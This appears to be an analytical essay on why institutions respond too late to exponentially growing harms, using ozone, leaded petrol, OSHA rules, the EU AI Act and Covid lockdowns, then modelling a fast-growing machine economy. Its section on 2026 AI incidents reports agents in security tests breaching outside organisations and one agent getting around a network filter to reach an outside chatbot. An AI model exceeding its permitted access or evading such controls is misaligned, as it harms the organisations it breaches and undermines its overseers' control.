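2. Scientists find the cause.
3. People with authority decide to act.
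4. Officials write a rule and, if necessary, defend it in court.
5. Firms and households comply.
6. The harm stops growing.

The response lag starts at detection, so it doesn't include the time taken to notice the threat. But slow noticing also uses up warning time, because it raises the detection level. The stages can also overlap or happen in a different order.

### Ozone and lead

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. No one had yet observed this loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and in September 1987 governments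 signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit such chemicals. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

The treaty therefore came 13 years after the warning, but only 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. Rich countries took another eight years to comply. Recovery is taking longest, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

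Governments signed the Montreal Protocol about two weeks before researchers announced the results of the flights that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that the largest, DuPont, had supported international limits since the year before.

Institutions took much longer to act on leaded petrol, although people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924. Sales stopped in 1925, when the US Surgeon General held a conference on the additive, and resumed the next year after a short study found no grounds for a ban. For the next forty years, the companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research into its safety.

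The US Environmental Protection Agency first ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, 48 years after the conference, and manufacturers fought the order in court until 1976. American petrol stations could sell leaded fuel for ordinary cars until the end of 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Nearly all the delay came from deciding to act and complying, because the effect itself was quick. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell, the average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third.

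### Seven years for a safety standard

Writing a rule can take years even when nobody disputes that a hazard kills people. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took between 15 months and 19 years to issue each of its standards from 1981 to 2010, with an average of more than seven years. Testimony to the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) gave the average as 7 years and 9 months and added that more than a quarter of the rules took over ten years.

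According to the same testimony, workers died during one such delay. A federal safety board had recommended that OSHA issue a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers, and three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. OSHA was still working on the rule nearly six years after the recommendation.

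Officials and outside experts told GAO that the delays were caused by added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and rigorous judicial review. For example, when OSHA gave priority to one standard, work on several others slowed.

Some of this delay seems avoidable. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that Congress had set deadlines for 9 of the 58 standards GAO examined, and that OSHA finished those in half the time on average. Congress may have set deadlines mainly for rules that already had strong support, in which case the deadlines explain only part of the difference.

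OSHA can also issue emergency standards without the usual procedure. But at the time of the audit it had not done so since 1983, according to Construction Dive, a trade publication. It next used the power in June 2021, for Covid-19, more than a year into the pandemic.

The European Union's AI Act has taken about as long as an average OSHA standard. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed most of them to 2 December 2027. That will be about 6.6 years after the proposal, which is also the warning time in the standard example of a harm that doubles every year.

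About half of the 6.6 years went into agreeing on the law and half into giving companies time to prepare. Some parts of the Act applied sooner, including bans on certain uses from February 2025. But the count starts at the proposal, and the Commission had already published its plans for regulating AI in February 2020. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for the kind of general-purpose model it runs on.

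### Covid-19 in the spring of 2020

Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions. She called February 2020 a lost month because scientists knew by then that the virus had spread beyond China and was making far more people in China seriously ill than official figures showed. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that ministers in Northern Ireland and Scotland discussed Covid only under "any other business" until 24 and 25 February.

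By 12 March, attempts to contain the virus had failed. On 16 March the UK government asked people to avoid pubs, offices and unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The government moved from voluntary to compulsory measures in seven days, which is very fast for a rule that restricted almost everyone in the country.

The British government did not act fast compared with the spread of COVID-19. Nobody knew exactly how quickly cases were doubling, and most early estimates of the doubling time were too long. Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, reported that the government's forecasts had at first assumed five days. When Boris Johnson announced the voluntary measures, he warned that cases could double every five or six days (Rev, 2020). The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told Peston on 17 March that the new baseline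 was 4.3 days. Two days later, Jombart, Jit and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England*, estimated about seven days, with an uncertainty range from 4 to 40. On the day of the lockdown, *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the record of a meeting of the government's scientific advisers, put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days.

Even the right decision could not help hospitals immediately, because people already infected would still fall ill. SPI-M-O (2020), a group of modellers who advised the government, warned on 20 March that any measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions to intensive care. At one doubling every three to four days, admissions could double at least three more times before then.

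#### What did a week cost?

According to Hallett, the evidence suggests that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. For the United States, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that social distancing one week earlier would have prevented 52.6 percent of reported infections and 49.4 percent of reported deaths up to 3 May. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, cite these US figures and a simulation of New York City in which acting a week earlier reduces cases by the end of May from 203,261 to 41,366, and acting a week later raises them to 1,407,600.

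*Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, describes similar results for shorter delays. In a model of Germany, starting social distancing five days earlier or later changed the number of cases by at least a factor of three. In a model of China, acting five days later led to 351,874 cases by the end of April, compared with 40,991 for acting five days earlier.

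The last column gives the doubling time that would produce each result if the only effect of a delay were to let cases keep doubling.

| Place | Change in timing | Estimated result | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | One week earlier | 48% fewer deaths | 7.4 days |
| United States | One week earlier | 49.4% fewer reported deaths | 7.1 days |
| New York City | One week earlier | 80% fewer cases | 3.0 days |
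| New York City | One week later | 6.9 times as many cases | 2.5 days |
| Germany | Five days earlier or later | At least a threefold difference | 3.2 days or less |
| China | Five days late instead of five days early | 8.6 times as many cases | 3.2 days |

The national estimates for England and the United States are cautious. If English cases were doubling every three to four days, simple arithmetic suggests that acting a week earlier would have prevented 70 to 80 percent of deaths, not 48 percent. People may have been keeping their distance before the government asked them to, which would mean the week's delay caused fewer deaths. The models also differ in what they count and the date they count up to, so the last column is not a measurement of the virus.

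Critics of the Inquiry's figure object mostly to how the Inquiry presented it. The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" the 48 percent reduction. In February 2026, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry that this wording overstated the certainty of a result that depends on unavoidable assumptions. Its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, also corrects what the figure refers to. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures by a week. The summary described only an earlier lockdown, which would presumably have saved fewer lives because the virus would still have spread unchecked until 16 March.

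In the Inquiry's reply, Connah (2026) pointed out that the regulator did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson go further and argue that models cannot prove what would have happened. That is true, but it also means that models cannot prove the delay was harmless.

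Comparisons between real places give weaker support for the value of acting early. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* treated the timing of an order as a continuous variable and found that it had only a modest effect, about one day, on when cases and deaths peaked. The effect was much stronger in regions that acted late, which may mean that orders lose much of their value after a certain date. These findings are about the timing of peaks, not the number of deaths, so they can't settle whether the figure of 23,000 is right.

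Acting too early also does harm. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that British presentations of the evidence tended to exaggerate the risk from Covid and play down the risks of the measures against it. Hallett also says lockdowns delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and harmed children. She doesn't recommend lockdowns in general, and thinks stricter measures before 16 March might have made the first one shorter or even unnecessary.

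### AI incidents in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 did much less harm than a pandemic, but they are a test of how fast AI companies respond when their own systems cause harm. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

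By 18 August, 29 days later, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic took longer to notice that its models had breached three organisations during faulty security tests. The tests went back to April, and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

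Outsiders can wait even longer to find out. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal happened on 18 June, and the report reached the government on 10 September, 84 days later. However quickly a government works, it can't begin to decide anything until it knows.

OpenAI reacted faster in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If so, the lag was weeks or months rather than five days. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had better safeguards, and Reuters reported on 28 September that it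 had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses were quick because each company was stopping its own computers and needed no new law, agreement with competitors or proof that would satisfy a judge. A machine economy would have many owners, and a firm that switched off its factories would lose business to those that did not. The time these companies took to act is therefore closer to the minimum response lag than to a typical one.

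### How much of the delay comes from the bias?

Teichman and Zamir suggest that the law may systematically respond late to anything that grows exponentially, either because officials underestimate the growth or because they understand it but answer to voters who don't. In the second case, teaching officials about compounding would achieve little.

Some events in the pandemic fit this explanation. In the early weeks, Donald Trump repeatedly pointed to the low number of confirmed American cases, which was much like judging Bartlett's bottle by how empty it looked at 11:55. New York's mayor postponed closing schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. The British governments knew that up to 80 percent of people might become infected in a reasonable worst case, but they still failed to hurry, as one would expect of people who misjudge how soon a growing number becomes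 large.

Teichman and Zamir write that strong causal claims are impossible and that the bias is clearly not the only cause in any of their examples. Nobody has measured the bias of a cabinet or a parliament. All the experiments they review tested individuals, even the one in which Wagenaar and Sagaria questioned members of a conservation committee in Pennsylvania.

Mistaken measurements could have caused the same delay. Suppose cases in Britain were doubling every 3.5 days in mid-March, but officials calculated correctly from a mistaken estimate of 5.5 days. If hospitals were three doublings from running out of beds, officials would think they had 16.5 days when they had 10.5. That six-day difference is nearly as long as the week in the Inquiry's estimate. A typical participant in the online experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, if given the correct 3.5 days, would have acted as though the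 doubling time were 6 to 6.5 days. So we can't tell from a late decision alone whether the people who made it misjudged the growth or had the wrong doubling time.

The British case provides direct evidence of poor information. According to BBC News, the Inquiry found that scientific advisers did not recommend abandoning containment on 12 March because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Epidemiologists work with exponentials every day, so trouble understanding them does not seem to explain the mistake. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up containment and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry considered this the wrong approach. Such caution could delay a response to any threat, including one that does not compound.

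Hallett found many of the same failings that autumn, but missing information cannot explain them. Scientists understood the virus much better by then, testing had improved and everyone expected a second wave. In her view, a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the one that began on 5 November, or even made it unnecessary. Every minister had already seen what a few weeks of doubling could do. Exponential growth bias may have persisted anyway, as it does in experiments even after considerable instruction, but a simpler explanation is that ministers dreaded the damage another lockdown would do.

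Costs and the bias are hard to separate as reasons for delay because they reinforce each other. Teichman and Zamir point out that everyone can see what it costs to close businesses today, while the benefit depends on a forecast that feels exaggerated. People also tend to believe what suits their political group when facts are disputed. A politician who mentions the economy may be weighing real losses against an underestimate of the harm, and neither the politician nor an observer can easily tell how much each affected the decision.

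Exponential growth bias explains less of the delay in the slow cases. Most of the hazards that OSHA regulates don't double, yet its standards still took more than seven years on average. Petrol companies had money at stake for decades, whatever anyone believed about growth. Europe's lawmakers spent years negotiating and then gave companies years to comply, as they do with many laws on subjects that hardly change. If everyone had understood compounding perfectly, they might have decided sooner, but the courts, consultations and transition periods would have remained.

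The bias could still lengthen those stages indirectly. People who expect a threat to grow in a straight line see little reason to prepare a fast procedure for it. None of the UK's governments had planned for a compulsory lockdown before they imposed one, and Hallett thinks they should have worked out from the start how to introduce and lift restrictions. Nobody has tested whether exponential growth bias causes this lack of preparation, and reluctance to spend money on unlikely disasters would also produce it.

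Teichman and Zamir propose giving more influence to experts who use mathematical models. They note that the British government moved towards a lockdown after researchers at Imperial College London published their projections. A model can remove the error in extrapolating growth, but its forecast still depends on the doubling time, and British estimates in March 2020 ranged from three or four days to about seven. Teichman and Zamir accept that early data often can't show whether growth is exponential, and that treating every fast-growing thing as an emergency would be too cautious. They recommend close monitoring instead, which improves the forecasts, but the harm keeps growing in the meantime.

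## How much of the warning time would be left?

Institutions act in time only if the response lag is shorter than the warning time. When their action takes effect, the fraction of the warning time still left is

1 − τ/W.

The fraction of the warning time left is 1 − τ/W, where τ is the response lag and W is the warning time, which equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between detection and the lethal level. If W is ten years and τ is four years, 60 percent is left. If the result is negative, the harm becomes lethal before anyone stops it.

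All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody can measure the doubling time of a machine economy because none exists, the known response lags come from other kinds of threat, and the 1 percent detection threshold is a round number. The formula gives the consequences of these assumptions but not the chance that they are true.

### Growth during the lag

If institutions take time τ to respond to a harm that doubles every T, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(τ/T) in that time. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments restricted contact. New measures typically had no visible effect for at least nine days, enough time for cases to double three times, or grow eightfold.

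This happened in Britain after 13 March 2020, when the government told people with symptoms to isolate. Daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for nine days. Infected people took about five days to fall ill and about five more to reach hospital, and people who stayed at home with symptoms weren't tested.

Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the delay are often more useful for deciding when to act than the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The reproduction number doesn't measure how quickly those infections happen. With a three-day doubling time and a nine-day delay, a government that wants to keep cases below a threshold has to act by the time they reach one eighth of it.

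For a harm with lethal level L, the same reasoning gives a latest safe starting level of

L × 2^(−τ/T).

A response that starts at exactly this "safe" level leaves no margin for error, because it stops the growth just as the harm becomes lethal. *Exponential Growth and Doubling Time*, a lesson from the American science teachers' association NSTA, describes a pond that water lilies cover in thirty days, doubling daily. It asks on what day people who love the pond would realise there was a problem, and notes that there is no strict answer. But if they needed five days to stop the lilies, they would have to start by day 25, when the lilies covered only 3 percent of the pond.

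Delay matters a great deal when something keeps doubling. Binder notes that a country with a two-year head start in a machine economy would have four times the production of its rival. If harm grew at the same rate, a regulator who acted two years late would face four times as much of it.

### From 38 years to one month

The table assumes detection at 1 percent of the lethal level and a constant doubling time.

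| Doubling time | Warning time | Left after a one-year lag | Left after a five-year lag | Latest safe start for a five-year lag (share of L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 years | 252 years | Over 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 5 years | 33 years | 97% | 85% | 50% |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 92% | 62% | 18% |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 85% | 25% | 3% |
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 40% | Nothing | One millionth |
| 1 month | 0.55 years | Nothing | Nothing | Less than a billionth of a billionth |

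A doubling time of 38 years means growth of about 1.8 percent a year, slightly less than the recent growth of the world's energy use. The world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At that rate, a five-year lag would still leave 97 percent of the warning time. The electricity use of data centres doubles about every five years. Binder estimates that a machine economy would double in roughly two years without fossil fuels and one year with them. The last two rows are more speculative, but *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, and a five-year lag is already too long at that rate.

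At today's rate of economic growth, a five-year lag hardly matters, which may be why institutions can be so slow. With yearly doublings, the same lag uses up three quarters of the warning time. An OSHA safety standard takes more than seven years on average, which would use up all of it. A response that takes ten years would have to start at 0.1 percent of the lethal level, well before detection at 1 percent.

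The 25 percent in the fourth row is the share of the warning time left, which is a poor guide to the damage. During those five years the harm grows from 1 percent of the lethal level to 32 percent. The response still counts as being in time, but many people might die at 32 percent of a level that would kill most of humanity.

A response can also turn out to be too weak. Pellis and colleagues observed that European governments brought in stronger and stronger measures during the pandemic, each of which took time to show an effect. If a harm doubles every year and each attempt to stop it takes three years, one attempt leaves 55 percent of the warning time. A second leaves 10 percent, which is not enough for a third.

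### If the doubling time shrinks

A machine economy might grow faster as it gains experience. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the growth rate could double after every three doublings, if robots become cheaper at the same pace as goods in the economy as a whole. Suppose this acceleration starts at detection and the harm grows at the same rate as production. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the remaining 0.64 of a doubling takes about two months. The warning time falls from 6.6 years to 4.7.

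A five-year lag left a quarter of the warning time before, but it is now slightly too long. In five years the harm now doubles eight times instead of five, so the latest safe starting level falls from 3 percent to 0.4 percent.

Growth would probably speed up gradually rather than in jumps. If the first doubling still takes a year and the growth rate rises smoothly, doubling each time the quantity doubles three times, the warning time is only about 3.8 years. If the growth rate doubles each time the quantity doubles, the warning time is about two years, with or without jumps. In that case, no starting level is low enough to allow for a lag of more than two years, because the model predicts an infinite quantity by then.

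Slow early doublings would have the opposite effect. Binder expects electricity generation to double in four years and again in another two. If a harm did the same after detection and then doubled every year, the warning time would be 10.6 years. A five-year lag would leave about half of that. But an official who assumed that every doubling would take as long as the first would calculate a warning time of almost 27 years.

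### What the forecasters would expect

Suppose a harm has just doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent of the lethal level. Someone who projects the last increase in a straight line expects the harm to grow by another half a percentage point in each doubling time, and so to reach the lethal level after 198 more doubling times. If it keeps doubling, it will get there in 6.64.

Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives a smaller example, in which disease cases rise from 500 to 1,000 in a week. If growth continues at that rate, cases will reach 8,000 in three more doublings, or three weeks, although 8,000 still seems far away. A straight line through the same two numbers reaches 8,000 after 14 weeks.

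A forecaster can draw a new line whenever new figures come in, so the error doesn't stay at 198. In the next table, the harm doubles every year and the forecaster redraws the line annually.

| Years since detection | Harm (percent of L) | Years left, straight-line forecast | Years left, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 198 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 23 | 3.6 |
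| 4 | 16 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The straight-line forecast gets more accurate every year, but not soon enough. If a response takes five years to take effect, it has to start when the harm is at about 3 percent, while the forecast still gives 62 years. A forecaster who waits until it gives five years will start when the harm is already at 29 percent and 1.8 years remain, so the response will take effect about 3.2 years too late.

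Few people are this biased when they can see a series curving upwards. A forecaster with a milder bias, who perceives half the true exponent, would think at detection that there was twice as much time left, 13.3 years instead of 6.6. Someone with the same error as the typical participant in Banerjee and colleagues' online experiment would expect slightly less, 11.5 to 12.3 years.

Even the milder bias makes a response late by half the time it takes. A forecaster who starts a five-year response when five years seem to be left has only two and a half, so the response comes two and a half years late. This delay is the same for any doubling time. By the time the response comes, a harm that doubles every five years would be 1.4 times the lethal level, and one that doubles every year would be 5.7 times that level.

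### Better detection, slower growth or a faster response?

The time left when a response takes effect is

T × log₂(L/D) − τ.

Three of these quantities are the most obvious to change. Making detection ten times as sensitive adds 3.3 doubling times. Halving the growth rate doubles T and therefore the whole warning time. Shortening the lag by one year adds one year to the time left.

The table compares these changes for a harm that people detect at 1 percent and need five years to stop.

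| Change | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every year | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years left | 1.6 years left | 3.3 years too late |
| Tenfold better detection | 14.9 years left | 5.0 years left | 2.5 years too late |
| Growth rate halved at detection | 21.6 years left | 8.3 years left | 1.7 years too late |
| Lag halved to 2.5 years | 10.8 years left | 4.1 years left | 0.8 years too late |

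Slower growth gains the most time in the first two columns. In the last column the shorter lag helps most, but none of the three changes is enough alone. Halving both the growth rate and the lag would leave ten months to spare.

Halving the growth rate leaves the same fraction of the warning time as halving the response lag, because each halves the number of doublings during the response. If the harm doubled every year before either change, that fraction is 62 percent, and the harm stops growing at 5.7 percent of the lethal level. Making detection ten times more sensitive instead leaves only 50 percent of the warning time, but the harm stops growing at 3.2 percent of the lethal level. Better detection can therefore prevent more damage even when slower growth leaves more years.

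Earlier detection may also slow the response, because weaker evidence persuades fewer people. Governments took far longer to act on the first warning about CFCs than on the report of the ozone hole. If a harm doubles every year, finding it at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent adds 3.3 years of warning, which helps only if the weaker evidence delays the response by less than that.

Slowing the growth helps most when done early, because it lengthens only the time that remains. If a harm doubles every year and there are 6.6 years of warning, halving the growth rate at detection adds another 6.6 years. Halving it five years later adds only 1.6 years.

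Shortening the lag is the most ordinary of the three, since much of a lag is spent waiting for measurements, meetings and court decisions. It can also reduce the restrictions needed. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a model in which a government adjusts its restrictions to measured case counts. Replacing hospital data that were 14 days old with public test results that were two days old reduced total cases by 80 percent and the average level of restrictions by 6.7 percent. The shorter delay allowed the modelled government to react more strongly to each change, so the improvement came from both fresher data and stronger reactions.

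### Ten degrees of waste heat

It would take about 17,800 TW of waste heat to cause ten degrees of warming, which stands in here for a lethal level. One percent of that is 178 TW, ten times what humanity uses now. If waste heat doubles every year and governments need five years to stop its growth, they have to start before it passes about 560 TW.

At 560 TW, energy use would be 31 times today's, which nobody could overlook, but the warming would be much easier to miss. That much heat would eventually warm the planet by about a third of a degree. Because the oceans warm slowly, the measured temperature would have risen by only about 0.05°C by then, on the same rough assumptions about the ocean as before.

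If a government started responding as soon as thermometers showed 0.1°C of warming, energy use would already be about 1,000 TW. The response would take five years, and growth would stop almost a year after waste heat had passed 17,800 TW. By then, only switching machines off could prevent ten degrees of warming. If the government instead started at 178 TW, it would finish with 1.6 years to spare. Energy use would then be about 5,700 TW, enough to cause 3.3°C of warming if it stayed there, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

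The warning could also come much later. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) treat waste heat as an important contributor to climate change once energy use reaches about 10,000 TW. They put the limit for human survival at 12°C of warming, which would take about 22,000 TW. At growth rates of 2 to 2.6 percent a year, they find that energy use would take 30 to 40 years to rise from the first level to the second. If energy use doubled every year, the same rise would take about 14 months.

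Uncertainty about the doubling time affects the warning time far more than uncertainty about the exact lethal level. If the doubling time were six months, one year or two years, the warning time from 178 TW would be 3.3, 6.6 or 13.3 years. If these were equally likely, the average would be 7.8 years, which is longer than a five-year response lag. But a government that planned for the average would still have a one-in-three chance of responding too late.

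Forecasters of waste heat have assumed the wrong growth rate before. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that energy use would grow by 7 percent a year, as it had in Western economies during a boom. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that waste heat would warm the planet by 12°C around 2090 at that rate, but not until 2290 at 2.6 percent, the rate that fits energy use since 1850.

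## Would growth slow or be stopped before the harm became lethal?

Energy use did not keep growing at the 7 percent a year that von Hoerner assumed. Plenty of other fast growth has also stopped, as when bacteria run out of food or an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele introduce exponential models with the reservation that they hold "at least for some periods of time". If a machine economy stopped growing early enough, or grew without doing more damage, people would survive even if institutions were slow to respond.

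### Growth that levels off

The simplest model of growth that meets a limit is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838. It has a ceiling, K, and growth slows as the quantity x approaches it:

growth rate = r × (1 − x/K).

Here r is the growth rate when the quantity is far below the ceiling. The quantity grows at 99 percent of r when it is at 1 percent of the ceiling, at half of r when it is at half the ceiling, and hardly grows when it is near the ceiling.

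On this curve, the ratio of what has been used to what remains, x/(K − x), keeps growing exponentially at the rate r. The warning time, counted in early doubling times, is therefore the number of times this ratio doubles between detection and the lethal level:

log₂[ L/(K − L) × (K − D)/D ].

Suppose the lethal level is half the ceiling and people detect the harm at 1 percent of the lethal level, or 0.5 percent of the ceiling. The ratio of the harm to the room left below the ceiling then rises from 1/199 at detection to 1 at the lethal level. That takes 7.64 doublings, only one more than the 6.64 it would take without a ceiling.

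| Lethal level as a share of the ceiling | Warning time (early doubling times) | Gain from levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 6.64 | None |
| 10% | 6.79 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 7.64 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 9.95 | 3.31 |
| 99% | 13.27 | 6.63 |
| 100% or more | The harm never becomes lethal | Unlimited |

Growth must level off eventually, but this adds very little time unless the ceiling is below the lethal level or only just above it. There is no general reason for the ceiling to be that low, since machines can tolerate heat and poisons that kill people. The ceiling also wouldn't be apparent from the data in time, because growth would have slowed by only half a percent at detection in the 50-percent case.

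Fuel would not run out soon enough to prevent lethal warming from waste heat. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use that grew 15 percent a year would take about 147 years to exhaust the deuterium in seawater, the main fuel for nuclear fusion, but only 67 years to boil the oceans. Sunlight sets a lower limit on energy use. If perfectly black solar panels covered all the world's land, they would warm the planet by about 8.6°C, on the same simple assumptions that give 27°C for panels over the whole globe. This is just below the 10°C used here as a stand-in for the lethal level, so an economy that used only solar power from land would stop growing just before the harm became lethal, though its panels would by then cover all farmland.

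Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow the growth of AI's energy use much earlier. Expensive electricity would make AI less profitable, and computers are becoming more efficient. Firms are also shifting from training models to running them, which takes less power per task, and they may run out of good human-written text to train on by 2032. All of these could matter in the next decade. But the shortage of text is mainly a reason to doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon, and it would not slow factories that such AI already ran.

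The objection that growth would stop in time is stronger for waste heat than for other harms. Waste heat would become lethal at about 1,000 times today's energy use, and an economic bottleneck or a material shortage could plausibly stop growth before then. A poison or a loss of farmland could become lethal in a much smaller economy, so growth would have to stop at a much lower level to prevent it.

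### Production without the damage

Production can also grow while a particular harm shrinks. People kept buying refrigerators after manufacturers stopped using CFCs, and kept driving after refiners took lead out of petrol. Once a harmless substitute has completely replaced a harmful substance, output can keep doubling without adding to that harm.

If output keeps doubling, an incomplete cleanup only delays the harm. If better methods remove 90 percent of the damage from each unit of output, total damage returns to its earlier level after 3.3 doublings. If they remove 99 percent, it returns after 6.6. Even the 99 percent reduction, which would be an impressive feat of engineering, would have to be repeated within seven years if output doubled yearly, and the next reduction would have to come from the remaining 1 percent.

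Switching from fuel to solar energy would be a partial cleanup of this kind for heat, allowing at most 1.7 more doublings. It would help more by slowing growth, since Binder expects an economy that gives up fossil fuels to double in about two years instead of one. But some countries might refuse to switch because of that slower growth. After four years, a country that kept burning coal and gas would have 16 times its original production, while one that had switched would have four times. Binder thinks climate effects, not scarcity, will eventually limit the burning of fossil fuels, but that would require somebody to act on those effects.

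Industry could also move off the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. They note that several companies are planning data centres in orbit and that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. Data centres suit orbit because they can radiate their heat into space and send only information back to Earth. A steel mill in orbit would have to ship its steel down, and power beamed to the ground from a satellite would still heat the planet.

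Moving industry into space would protect the Earth only if industry on the ground stopped growing. If nine tenths of all industry moved into orbit and the remaining tenth kept doubling, the move would delay the harm by 3.3 doublings, the same as a 90-percent cleanup. Companies might move because space was cheaper, but land, materials and customers would keep attracting factories to Earth unless governments limited industry on the ground.

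The most persuasive version of the objection is that a richer society can afford more repairs. Suppose removing a year's pollution costs 2 percent of output. If output and pollution both double, the cleanup costs twice as much but still takes 2 percent of output. A machine economy could in principle keep doubling this way without pollution building up.

Cleanup would work only if machines could reverse the damage, the cost per tonne didn't rise, and owners were willing to pay or a government could force them to. Many pollutants might meet the first two conditions, but waste heat does not, because it can leave the planet only by radiating into space. Engineers could compensate by blocking sunlight, but offsetting ten degrees of warming from waste heat would mean blocking about 15 percent of sunlight. After one more doubling, they would have to block 29 percent, depriving crops of light they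 need.

### People can see the factories

People would see new power plants and mines long before the planet as a whole was in trouble, so they might act against a machine economy without waiting for the harm.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, complains that in scenarios of gradual AI disaster, society's reactions only ever make the danger worse while people look on passively. He expects the opposite. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society triggered by the mere expectation of very powerful AI, perhaps before such AI exists.

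Historical cases support Jedlička's view, since people have resisted new technologies without waiting for measurable physical harm. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by planting bad data, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were.

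Local damage would also come early. Suppose waste heat has reached 1 percent of the lethal level, and the machines that produce it cover 1 percent of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of the United States. Within that area, they release as much heat per square metre as the lethal level would release over the whole planet. Wind would carry much of it away, but people nearby would still notice the heat without satellite measurements.

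However, most protests against machines have been about jobs, and governments or companies can settle those disputes with money. In Critch and Russell's fictional account of how automated industry might ruin the planet, dismissed workers get generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on, and life improves in almost every country. People therefore have little reason to protest until the physical damage begins.

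Resistance can fail too. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the industry, to defend it. Existing evidence shows that some people react early, but not that they slow the technology.

### Could AI speed up the institutions?

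A society with AI good enough to run factories could also use it to regulate them. AI could monitor millions of sensors, trace a pollutant to its source and draft a rule in an afternoon. Robots could then refit the factories, so the long compliance periods in current laws might shrink to months.

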